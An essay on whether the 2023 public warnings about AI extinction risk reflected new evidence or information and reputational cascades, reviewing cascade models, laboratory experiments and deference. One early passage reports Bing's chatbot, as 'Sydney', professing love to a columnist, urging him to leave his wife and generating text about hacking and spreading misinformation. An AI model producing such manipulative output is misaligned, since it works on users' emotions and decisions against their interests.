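# Information cascades and media attention as drivers of the 2023 AI risk statements

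## The AI risk statements of 2023 and what needs explaining

In 2023 hundreds of scientists, company executives and public figures declared that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause human extinction. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, as Business Insider reported, but in 2023 more prominent people joined him. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who received the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. Some also gave their p(doom), the field's term for a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Definitions and time spans vary between speakers, so two people who both answer "10%" may mean different things.

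There are two broad explanations for the change. On the evidence-driven account, people raised their estimates because they saw what new AI systems could do or met better arguments. On the cascade account, earlier statements and the attention they drew led to many of the later ones, with little new evidence at each step. The two are hard to tell apart, partly because so much happened at once. In March 2023 alone, OpenAI released a more powerful AI model, and more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed an open letter asking for a pause in training anything stronger.

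### Chronology

| Date | Event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI releases a free chatbot, which gains a million users in five days. |
| February 2023 | Bing chatbot | Microsoft adds a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and a New York Times columnist publishes a disturbing conversation with it. |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI releases a more powerful model than the one behind ChatGPT. |
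| 22–29 March 2023 | Pause letter | The Future of Life Institute dates its open letter 22 March; the press reports it on 29 March. |
| Late March 2023 | Yudkowsky in Time | Yudkowsky argues that a pause is too little and that the labs must "shut it all down". |
| 1 May 2023 | Hinton leaves Google | Hinton announces that he has left in order to speak freely about the dangers of AI. |
| 16 May 2023 | US Senate hearing | Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asks senators to regulate advanced AI. |
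| 30 May 2023 | Extinction statement | The Center for AI Safety publishes one sentence with more than 350 signatures. |
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit | The British government hosts an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. |

ChatGPT was a smaller technical step than the public reaction suggests. OpenAI (2022) introduced it as a "sibling model to InstructGPT", an existing OpenAI system, and offered it free to learn how people would use it. The launch was so quiet that many OpenAI employees missed it. Some of those who knew bet on how many people would try the program in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account that Willison (2023) reproduced. How much new evidence people gained that winter therefore depended on their experience with language models (programs that produce text by predicting which words come next). Someone who had never used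 one could learn a great deal from an evening with ChatGPT, while an engineer who had worked with InstructGPT probably learned less about the technology than about how the public would react to it.

The Bing episode supplied a different kind of evidence. Microsoft presented its chatbot on 7 February 2023, and Mollman (2023), writing in Fortune, described the surprise at how strangely it soon behaved. The best-known case came from Kevin Roose's *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023). Over two hours the program, using the name Sydney, generated declarations of love for Roose, appeals to leave his wife, and text about hacking computers and spreading misinformation. Roose cautioned that he had steered the conversation towards the program's "shadow self", a term from Carl Jung, and that the chatbot could not carry out any of the acts it described. The Irish Times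 reprinted the article, including these caveats, a day later as *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023). One long conversation steered by the questioner is weak evidence about extinction, but Roose came away with a new worry that such systems would learn to influence people and might one day become capable of dangerous acts of their own.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

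The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, organised the first of the year's two collective texts. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not do so quickly. FLI gave its reasons as a series of questions about whether to let machines spread propaganda, whether to automate away all jobs, whether to build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. The letter does not contain the word "extinction", and someone worried only about propaganda or unemployment could honestly have signed it.

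The letter's footnotes show that FLI based its concern both on new evidence and on other people's earlier statements. FLI cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a paper on early experiments with the model to support the claim that current systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". It supported the claim that the leading labs acknowledged profound risks with two press interviews. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind urged caution in the first, from January, and Altman admitted to being a little scared in the second, from mid-March.

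Most signatories had no part in the drafting. FLI staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, and everyone else heard of it only when asked to sign, as FLI explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023). The first press reports, among them one by Fortune (2023), gave more than 1,100 signatures; FLI's own count on 5 May was 27,565. The early lists were unreliable. Someone shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, and unknown people added false names before FLI had improved its checks. FLI also conceded that some genuine signatories did not agree with all of it. The labs did not adopt the pause, according to the overview *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*

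Public warnings continued through May. Hinton left Google, saying on Twitter that he wanted to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google" (quoted in Neowin, *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google*, 2023). Two weeks later, Altman appeared before a Senate subcommittee with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," Altman told the senators.

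The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised the second collective text and published it on 30 May. David Krueger, then an academic at the University of Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence in place of a longer letter. The 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." CAIS confirmed signatures by email or personal contact (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023) and so avoided FLI's trouble with false names. Executives from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but no leader of Meta did.

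Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, deliberately kept the text short to unite experts who disagreed about specific dangers and remedies. He told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that a menu of 30 interventions would have diluted the message. The resulting sentence contains no probability, date or policy. People with a p(doom) of 2% and 90% could both sign it, since even a small chance of extinction might deserve a high priority.

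CAIS was also open about wanting to change what other people would say. In the preamble it wrote that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks and that it hoped to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and everyone knows that the others know it too. The organisers first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and it then circulated in the major labs, where some employees signed. Any later signatory who saw those names learned something about their colleagues' opinions.

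Governments were paying attention by then. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully". At the Bletchley summit in November, Britain and the United States each set up a government institute to evaluate advanced AI.

### Four meanings of "rising concern"

On the day of the extinction statement, Goudarzi (2023) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists about "growing concern" over AI since the release of ChatGPT. Many reporters used similar words that spring. "Growing concern" can refer to at least four different things, and evidence that one of them rose is often weak evidence that another did.

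It can mean a private belief, the probability a person would give if nobody were listening. Outsiders cannot observe this belief directly, and anonymous surveys or candid interviews are the closest they can get.

It can also mean a publicly stated probability. The number a speaker gives on a podcast depends on what they believe, but also on the question, their definition of doom and who will hear the answer. If no interviewer ever asks someone, that person has no public p(doom), however worried they may be.

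A signature is a cruder measure of opinion than a number, because it records agreement with someone else's words and allows no degrees. Signature totals also tend only to grow while a list stays open. The pause letter grew from about 1,100 names to 27,565 in five weeks, which shows how many people the campaign had reached and persuaded to sign, but not whether any of them was more worried in May than in March.

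The volume of news coverage is the easiest of the four to measure. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared articles from before and after the release of ChatGPT, using software that detects words associated with particular themes. The share of articles with at least one theme of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, a statistically significant increase. But the software counted ordinary words such as "risk", "harm" and "safe" as signs of danger, so the result doesn't show how many articles were about extinction. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish press, used human coders to sort articles by the type of risk they discussed. The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, with the largest increase in those on short-term risks. Articles on long-term risks, including human extinction, increased more modestly, and most of the articles in the study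 made no central argument about risk.

Yudkowsky's behaviour that spring shows how one of these quantities can change on its own. In March he declined to sign the pause letter because he thought it did not go far enough. In May he signed the extinction statement, as Worley noted in *Statement on AI Risk* (2023). A tally of well-known people who had signed a warning about AI would have gone up by one between those dates because the text on offer had changed. Nothing suggests that Yudkowsky, after two decades of warnings, had become more worried. He stated no new probability by signing, because the statement contains none, and one more name among 350 can hardly have affected the amount of news coverage.

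In March, Hinton told CBS that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, but that he now thought it might take 20 years or less. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reported that he did not sign the pause letter. Measuring concern by counting signatures in April would therefore have missed a change of mind by one of the founders of the field. That change was about how soon such AI would arrive, not how likely it is to kill everyone.

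### Candidate explanations

Several explanations could account for the statements of 2023, and more than one may apply to the same person.

- New evidence: people used GPT-4 or read about its abilities, and revised their estimates accordingly.
- Copying: people took the alarm of well-informed others as a reason for alarm, and when each person in a sequence rationally copies earlier choices and stops acting on what they know themselves, the result is an information cascade.
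- Reputation: people repeated what respected colleagues were saying in order to keep their standing, whatever they believed, which makes a reputational cascade.
- Release of views long held: people who had practised preference falsification, meaning that they hid their real view for fear of the social cost, spoke up once the cost fell.
- Selection effects: journalists and organisers turned to people who were already worried, so that audiences heard higher numbers although nobody had changed their mind.

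Hendrycks himself favoured the explanation that signatories were disclosing views they had long held. He described the extinction statement to Roose as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private, and he thought it a common misconception that only a handful of people in AI held such fears. His testimony deserves some weight because he had spoken with many of the signatories, but he also organised the statement and had an interest in presenting the worry as widespread and sincere. Disclosure is also hard to distinguish from copying, because one researcher may see a public list of eminent names and admit an old fear, while another may see it and become afraid for the first time, and both would sign the same statement.

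None of these explanations shows whether the warnings were correct. A belief can spread socially and still be true. Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer, for example, got the belief from doctors, teachers and cigarette packets and have never read a study on it. People can also examine new evidence for themselves and draw the wrong conclusion.

Critics of the extinction statement questioned both the signatories' motives and the claim itself. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote in a tweet that Goudarzi quoted that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract people from practices such as data theft. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) accepted that AI capabilities had leapt in 2023 and that this had perhaps made extinction more likely, but they argued that other risks from AI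 were as important and far more urgent. If Bender was right about the motives, the danger from AI was no smaller, but outsiders had less reason to treat the length of the list as evidence of it. This is because 350 people who each reached a judgement separately provide far more information than 350 people who followed the first ten.

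## How judgements spread without new evidence

An outsider reading a list of 350 names cannot tell how many independent judgements it reflects. Economists began to model this problem in the early 1990s. They found that when sensible people decide one after another, they can end up acting on what the first two knew, even if each person has some information of their own and wants only to be right. Other researchers have studied cases where people announce a number instead of a yes or no, and where they care about their reputation as well as the truth.

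### The binary model

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) imagined people deciding one after another whether to adopt or reject something, such as a new medical treatment. The treatment is either good or bad, with equal probability at the start. Each person privately receives one piece of evidence, which economists call a signal. It is correct with probability p, which is above one half, independently of whether anyone else's is correct. Everyone sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them, and nobody gains anything by conforming.

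In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of thirty years of this research, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) call the first three people Ann, Bob and Carol. Suppose p is 70%. Ann has only her own signal. If it is favourable, she thinks there is a 70% chance that the treatment is good and adopts it, and everyone behind her can infer her signal from her choice.

Bob sees Ann adopt. If his own signal is favourable, he is 84% confident that adopting is right, so he adopts too. If his signal is unfavourable, it cancels out Ann's, which leaves him at 50%, and he tosses a coin.

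If Ann and Bob chose differently, Carol knows that their signals were opposed. These cancel out, so she follows her own signal, as Ann did. If they both adopted, she knows that Ann's signal was favourable and that Bob's probably was, although his may have been unfavourable and he tossed a coin. The chance of two adoptions is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 59.5%, when the treatment is good, and 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 19.5%, when it is bad. So before she looks at her own signal, Carol gives the treatment a 75% chance of being good (59.5 divided by 79). An unfavourable signal would lower that to 57%, still above half, so she adopts regardless of her signal.

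This is an information cascade. Dan, who comes next, learns nothing from Carol's choice, because she would have made it in any case. He faces the same decision she did and makes the same choice, and so does everyone after him. Two early rejections produce a cascade of rejection in the same way.

Cascades start quickly in this model. With p at 70%, there is a 79% chance that one has begun after two people and a 96% chance after four. The crowd settles on the right choice with probability p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)], or 75.3%, so about 25% of cascades are wrong. Someone who ignored everybody else would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching hundreds of other people hardly helps. Eleven people who shared their signals and went with the majority would be wrong about 8% of the time.

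The exact figure depends on what Bob does when he is undecided. In a revised version of the survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues have him follow his own signal instead of tossing a coin. Two matching choices then always reflect two matching signals, and the share of wrong cascades falls to about 16%. Under both rules the outcome depends heavily on the order in which people arrive. If the first two signals are favourable and the next twenty are unfavourable, everyone still adopts.

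The survey's real-life examples include patients on transplant waiting lists who turned down good kidneys because patients ahead of them had done so. Another example is an experiment with several separate online music markets, where people could see which songs earlier visitors had downloaded. The popularity rankings differed widely between markets, as one would expect if early choices strongly influenced later ones.

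### Why cascades break easily

The thousandth person in a cascade has no more information than Carol had. Suppose somebody then publishes a study against the treatment, and such studies, like the private signals, are right 70% of the time. The general estimate falls from 75% to 57%. If the next person also has an unfavourable signal, their estimate drops to 36% and they reject the treatment, although a thousand people before them adopted it. Even a study that was right only 60% of the time would make people use their own signals again.

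Bikhchandani and colleagues considered this fragility the main difference between cascades and other kinds of conformity. When people conform because they fear punishment or like to fit in, each new conformist adds to the pressure on the next, whereas further adoptions in an information cascade add nothing. A little outside evidence can therefore make the correct cascade much more likely. With signals that are right 75% of the time, the crowd ends up in the correct cascade 81% of the time. If the authorities release on average one more signal of that quality for every thousand people, the figure rises to 86%, and with ten it reaches 98%.

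People may abandon a cascade even when no new evidence arrives. In an example from a survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, there is a 10% chance that the correct choice is redrawn at random after the hundredth person, and so a 5% chance that it changes. That possibility leads the next person to rely on their own signal. A new cascade then forms, with about a 9% chance of reversing the old one, so behaviour changes more often than the correct choice does.

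The model also implies that listening to the best-informed member first can make a group less accurate. If Ann's signals are right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, Bob follows her even when his own signal disagrees, and so does everybody after him. The whole crowd then depends on Ann's signal and is right 71% of the time, compared with 75% if she were no better informed than the rest. The survey gives an old remedy from the Talmud, which says that the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority so that the junior judges could not simply follow their elders.

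Experts can end cascades as well as start them. Someone with much stronger evidence than the people who decided before them will act on it, and those who decide later can learn from the change. If private evidence can be arbitrarily strong, the group eventually settles on the truth, although this can take so long that an observer could not tell the delay from a permanent mistake.

This holds only if people see one another's conclusions without the reasons. When they can also see one another's signals, evidence keeps accumulating and late decisions are almost always right. The extinction statement, a single sentence followed by a list of names, fairly closely matched the model's conditions. But many of the signatories had also argued their case in papers and interviews, and anyone deciding whether to sign could have read those or called a colleague.

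### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with two urns. One held two balls of one kind and one of another, and the other held the reverse. The experimenters chose an urn at random. Each participant in turn privately saw a ball drawn from it, then publicly guessed which urn it was, earning money for a correct guess. A single ball indicated the right urn two times in three. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early guesses leaned far enough to one side to make copying rational. In those 41 rounds, participants followed the earlier guesses against their own evidence, as the theory predicted, and sometimes the whole group was wrong.

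The participants followed cascades less consistently than the people in the model, though. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, noted that Anderson and Holt's participants broke with a cascade more than a quarter of the time when their own ball contradicted it. Anderson and Holt had used sequences of only six decisions, which gave little opportunity to see what happened next. Goeree and colleagues ran sequences of 20 and 40. Cascades formed in every sequence, but they usually collapsed and formed again. Only 8 of the 116 sequences with 40 decisions contained a cascade that lasted to the end, whereas the standard theory predicts that practically all of them would.

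The breaks helped the groups to learn. In 84% of cases, the person who broke a cascade held a signal against it, so the next people had good reason to take the break seriously. When a group reversed its opinion, it moved from the wrong urn to the right one more often than the other way. Goeree and colleagues proposed that this happens because people make mistakes, and make them more often when they lose little by doing so. Carol, with an unfavourable signal and an estimate of 57%, loses little on average by going against the crowd, so she will sometimes do it. She would do it much less often if her signal were favourable. Both dissent and agreement therefore carry some information, and in their model the group's belief moves towards the truth in the long run.

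These experiments show that people copy others against their own evidence when copying makes sense, but they are also evidence against the idea that two early choices can permanently fix a group's opinion. It is less clear how far the results apply to scientists discussing AI. Participants knew exactly how reliable each signal was, and each received a new, independent one. The scientists did not know exactly how reliable their evidence was, and many had read the same papers, so their judgements were not based on independent evidence.

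Experimenters can also measure people's beliefs, which are usually hidden outside the laboratory, to distinguish a herd from a cascade. In economics, a herd is a group of people who all act alike, perhaps because each has good evidence for the same choice. They are in a cascade only if they would have acted that way regardless of their own evidence. Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, separated the two by measuring participants' beliefs as well as their choices, whereas a list of signatures records only choices.

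### Signatures and probabilities

Signing a statement is a yes-or-no act, like adopting or rejecting in the binary model. But a person stating a p(doom) can choose any number between 0% and 100%, so a small change in belief can produce a small change in the number.

Suppose that Ann, Bob and Carol announce probabilities instead of choices. Ann has a favourable signal and says 70%. Bob also has a favourable signal and says 84%. Carol has an unfavourable signal, which cancels one of theirs, so she says 70%. Dan can tell from the drop that her signal was unfavourable. In the yes-or-no version, Carol would have adopted like the others, and Dan could not have known what her signal was. When people state exact probabilities, others can infer every signal, so the group's estimate tends to get closer to the truth as more people speak.

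In 1993, the economist In Ho Lee showed that wrong cascades can arise when people choose from a limited set of options, but that behaviour generally converges on the correct choice when they can choose any point on a continuous scale. The classic cascade result therefore applies much better to the pause letter and the extinction statement, which people could only sign or not sign, than to the probabilities that people gave in interviews.

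Lee's result depends on how people use the scale. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that people often prefer round numbers, and rounding turns a continuous scale into a short list of options. Someone who believes 12% and someone who believes 8% may both say "10%", and a listener cannot tell which of them has seen worrying evidence. Even a fairly detailed scale may not help when each person's evidence is weak. In one example from the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, people can choose among 49 evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, but their signals are right only 51% of the time. The first person's signal is too weak to move them off the middle value, so they choose 0.5 whatever they have seen, and everyone after them does the same.

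Whether wrong cascades form also depends on how answers are rewarded. Lee's result applies when a near miss is almost as good as a hit. In the model the economist Abhijit Banerjee published in 1992, independently of Bikhchandani and his co-authors, people also choose from a continuous scale, but only an exact hit earns anything. Somebody who thinks an earlier person may have found the right number does best to copy it exactly, because even a small adjustment would lose the chance of a hit. Wrong cascades can then form despite the continuous scale. Nobody pays people for an accurate p(doom), and nobody would be left to pay them if the worst happened. But speakers can still gain or lose reputation, and if the safest number is the one a famous colleague has just given, their answers reveal little about what they think, even on a fine scale.

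### Counting the same evidence more than once

Stated probabilities can also become inaccurate without a cascade in the economists' sense, if listeners misjudge where the numbers came from. A probability can be written as odds, so 5% is odds of 1 to 19. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if false.

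Suppose everyone starts with a p(doom) of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and a technical report describes a new AI system doing something worrying. This observation is twice as likely if AI leads to catastrophe than if it doesn't, so its likelihood ratio is 2. Anyone who reads the report should move to odds of 2 to 19, a probability of about 9.5%.

Suppose five commentators read the report, and each says on a different podcast that their estimate has risen from 5% to 9.5%. A listener who hasn't read the report hears all five and assumes that each has found something different. Starting from 5%, the listener doubles the odds five times, passing through 9.5%, 17%, 30% and 46% to reach 63%. The listener has counted one observation five times, even though none of the commentators lied or made an error.

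The error can grow if the listener then goes on a podcast too. A second listener, who also started at 5%, hears the original five and then the first listener's 63%, and assumes that the 63% came from separate research. The second listener's odds rise to 1,024 to 19, or 98%, although the only evidence is still the one report.

Few people do such sums in their heads, and how far their estimates inflate depends on how they combine the numbers they hear. In a model associated with the statistician Morris DeGroot (1974), each person replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them. Someone who averaged the five commentators' figures would get 9.5%, which is exactly right in this case. But averaging fails when the commentators have separate evidence. If each had made a different observation with a likelihood ratio of 2, the listener should arrive at 63%, far above the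 average. The listener therefore needs to know how much the commentators' evidence overlaps, and cannot learn this from their figures alone.

People can partly remedy this by reporting their independent impressions, the estimates they would reach from their own reasoning before adjusting for what others think. The second listener could not have reached 98% if the first had reported an independent impression of 5% instead of 63%. But this wouldn't have prevented the first listener's mistake, because the five commentators had each reasoned for themselves about the same report.

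### Reputation and thresholds

The account so far assumes that people say what they believe. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) also considers reputational cascades, in which people may repeat the dominant view to win approval, even if they don't believe it. Each person who does this makes the view look more dominant, which increases the pressure on the next person to repeat it.

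Preference falsification, the subject of an earlier book by the economist Timur Kuran, can hide concern as well as doubt. A researcher who fears extinction may keep quiet while colleagues regard the risk as science fiction. If the fear later becomes respectable, a sceptical researcher may keep quiet instead. Public statements would then understate the profession's concern at first and overstate it later.

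In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) repeated the laboratory experiment and added a version that rewarded people for conforming, to represent proceedings in which people have an incentive to make their reports agree with those of others. Substantial cascades formed in that version too. An observer may be unable to tell whether a person conformed for a reward or learned from the group.

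The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) explains how such changes can be sudden. In his model, each person in a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person will join in. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts by breaking a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

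If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the instigator still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends with one participant. Granovetter remarked that a newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, even though 99 of the 100 people are the same. The number of people who act is therefore an unreliable guide to a group's opinions, and a sudden increase in that number may not mean that opinions have changed.

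The same arithmetic applies to speaking out. Suppose that 100 researchers privately put p(doom) at 10%, but each will say so only after a certain number of colleagues have. Two need one colleague to have spoken first, one needs two, another needs three, and so on up to 99. Nobody speaks, because nobody is willing to go first. Then one of the two who needed only one colleague leaves an employer who disliked such talk, and becomes willing to go first. That person speaks, the other follows, and soon all 100 have stated their estimate. To a journalist, the number of alarmed researchers would seem to have risen from zero to 100 in a few weeks, although nobody's private estimate had changed.

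An organiser can produce a similar result without waiting for a chain to form. If a campaign gathers 60 names in private and publishes them at once, everyone who needed up to 60 others to sign first can join immediately, even if nobody in the group was willing to be second. The Center for AI Safety published its statement with more than 350 names already attached, so anyone who had held back because too few others had signed could see that hundreds had.

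People can have thresholds for different reasons. One researcher may wait for ten colleagues to speak because that many are unlikely to be wrong, while another waits for ten because joining them offers protection from ridicule. Public statements could accumulate at the same rate in both cases, even though only the first researcher has changed their mind. Modest counter-evidence might persuade the first to reconsider, while the second may keep repeating the accepted view for as long as dissent risks ridicule.

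### Availability cascades

People often learn from others and worry about their reputation at the same time. Kuran and Sunstein call the combined process an availability cascade. They start from the availability heuristic, a term in psychology for the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The habit is often useful, since common events are usually easy to remember, but it misleads people when something is easy to remember only because everybody has been talking about it.

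An availability cascade usually begins with a striking event. People talk about it and reporters cover it, so examples come to mind more easily and the danger seems more likely. Some people believe in the danger because others seem to, while others go along to avoid appearing callous or ignorant. Both groups add to the talk, which makes the danger seem even more plausible. Kuran and Sunstein do not think it is irrational to learn from the crowd in this way. Most people know little firsthand about most risks and do well to take some guidance from others.

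A cascade may not sway people who have a lot of information of their own, and it can stay within a region, a social group or a circle of activists. A belief can therefore spread quickly among, for example, the employees of a few companies while the wider public hardly notices, or the reverse.

Some people try to set off such cascades on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs, meaning activists who direct public attention to a problem, interpret it for the public and keep it prominent to advance their aims. They may work in government, the media, companies or charities, and their motives can be selfish, altruistic or both. For instance, businesses that want to limit lawsuits publicise unusually large damages awards, and environmental organisations point to disasters such as Chernobyl. Kuran and Sunstein say explicitly that they do not mean to call the businesses'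 concerns unjustified. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety fit the description in that both set out to make a danger more prominent in public discussion. Describing them this way is not a judgement of their sincerity or of the size of the danger.

Kuran and Sunstein think availability campaigns often do good, because they can overcome public apathy and force debate about long-neglected problems. Their examples of availability cascades include the struggle for black civil rights and the rise and decline of McCarthyism. But they also argue that cascades can spread mistaken beliefs that last indefinitely and lead to wasteful or harmful laws. They propose safeguards including peer review of regulatory decisions, cost-benefit analysis, and an official website where anyone could look up the scientific evidence on a particular risk.

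Such safeguards work best where scientists can measure the risk. Officials can compare public fear of a pesticide with toxicological studies and cancer statistics, and decide whether the fear is out of proportion. No comparable statistics exist for human extinction, and the nearest substitute is expert opinion. If the experts have influenced one another, an official table of their estimates could reflect the same cascade it was meant to correct.

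## What would tell a cascade from a response to evidence

Every explanation for the 2023 statements predicts that more people would warn of extinction, so the growing number of warnings doesn't show which explanation is right. Their predictions differ on things that are harder to see, such as what people would have said anonymously and whether their estimates would have lasted after reporters lost interest.

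| Explanation | Anonymous answers | Private and public views | Order of statements | Spread of estimates | Consistency with AI timelines | After attention falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Rise after new models appear | Nearly the same | Matters little | Stays wide | Both change for the same reasons | Estimates last until new evidence arrives |
| Information cascade | Rise after prominent statements | Nearly the same | Matters a great deal | Narrows around prominent people's numbers | p(doom) may change alone | Estimates last, but modest counter-evidence can reverse them |
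| Reputational cascade | Hardly change | Public alarm exceeds private alarm | Matters a great deal | Narrow in public, wide in private | Public p(doom) may clash with private timelines | Public alarm fades once it stops winning approval |
| Release of hidden views | Already high before 2023 | Private alarm exceeds public alarm, then the gap closes | Affects when people speak, not what they believe | Widens in public, stays the same in private | Consistent since before 2023 | Private estimates last |
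| Selection effects | Stay the same if the same people answer | Nearly the same | Affects whom reporters ask next | Quoted estimates cluster at the high end | No individual changes either | Quoted numbers fall as reporters turn to other people |

Each row describes an explanation acting alone, whereas in 2023 several may have acted on the same person.

Evidence and copying affect the spread of estimates differently. Suppose one researcher has a p(doom) of 1% and another 20%, and both see evidence that doubles the odds. They move to about 2% and 33%, so the gap grows from 19 points to 31. If they had instead moved halfway towards a famous colleague's 50%, they would have ended at 25.5% and 35%, less than 10 points apart. A narrow spread doesn't prove copying, though, since people who discuss the same evidence for long enough may come to agree.

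AI timelines, or forecasts of when AI will reach some advanced level, offer another check. Suppose a researcher gives a 40% chance that AI capable of causing a catastrophe will exist by 2050, and a 10% chance that it would then cause one by that date, for a p(doom) of 4%. If GPT-4 persuades the researcher that such AI is 80% likely by 2050, p(doom) should double to 8%. A researcher who instead announces 30% but keeps the timeline at 40% must now think that such AI has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. A new argument about why AI would be hard to control could justify that change, but a chatbot's surprising abilities would not be enough. This check works only if the speaker gives a date, and many people who state a p(doom) don't.

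### Why anonymous surveys cannot settle it

Someone who exaggerates AI risk to please colleagues has little reason to do so in an anonymous survey, so a rise in anonymous risk estimates would count against a purely reputational cascade. If the same people answered both times, the rise would also count against a pure selection effect.

Sincere belief would not count against an information cascade, because people in a cascade believe what they say. If an anonymous survey had found the typical p(doom) rising from 5% in 2022 to 10% in 2023, a researcher who had spent a month testing GPT-4 and another who had only heard that Geoffrey Hinton was worried could both have honestly reported the higher figure. Bikhchandani and colleagues distinguish the belief a person would form from their own information alone from the belief they would form only by watching others. A survey answer combines the two,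 and the respondent may not know how much each contributed.

Researchers who study social influence outside the laboratory often see what people chose but not what those people would have chosen alone. *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences* (2024) calls this a "fundamental identification problem." In an experiment, the researcher can decide who sees whose answer, but few people who followed AI in March 2023 can have encountered GPT-4 without also hearing of the pause letter.

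People who didn't change their minds are also hard to interpret. *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences* describes two groups who ignore what others do: "idealists", who have very strong preferences, and "strong believers", whose existing opinion is too firm for others' behaviour to affect it much. A researcher whose p(doom) stayed at 2% throughout 2023 may have resisted the influence of their peers, but a strong enough prior opinion would have made GPT-4 equally unpersuasive to them.

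### Reasonable deference and double counting

Deference means adopting someone else's judgement because they know more, and everyone has to do it. The essay *Tools for deferring gracefully* gives examples ranging from flossing and vaccination to the feasibility of safe AI. A person might study one such question each month or year and would have to defer on the rest. Someone who raises their p(doom) because a better-informed researcher has done so is using evidence, just as a patient does when accepting a diagnosis. But a third person who hears both of them and treats their views as two independent judgements is counting the same evidence twice.

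Many people who work on AI risk belong to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, or the related rationalist community, which studies how to reason well. Both groups had discussed this problem on their forums for years before ChatGPT appeared. In October 2022, a month before its release, Clarke noted in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* that it had become fashionable to ask people for their timelines. He suspected that only a few had worked out their own, and that everything the community knew about the subject might come from about ten people. Members who kept hearing the same views would then think the question more settled than it was. Clarke suspected that discussions of p(doom) had a similar problem.

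Clarke also surveyed readers about whom they deferred to on timelines, and 91 responded. The most common answers were their own judgement and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as common as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. The respondents were volunteers on forums where people admire independent thinking, so they may have exaggerated their independence. Some of the less popular names may also have deferred to the more popular ones. The survey supports Clarke's suspicion that a few people had great influence, although it concerned timelines rather than extinction.

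One reader of Clarke's post, Evan Gaensbauer, described trying to trace a chain of deference. In 2018 more than a dozen people told him that AI was about to pass a certain threshold. When he asked why, they said that many smart people they trusted believed it. He spoke to a couple of those people, who cited other smart people and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Gaensbauer had forgotten what the threshold was but recalled that AI passed it about a year later. The dozen were right to trust Hassabis, but anyone who counted their views as a dozen separate forecasts would still have been overconfident.

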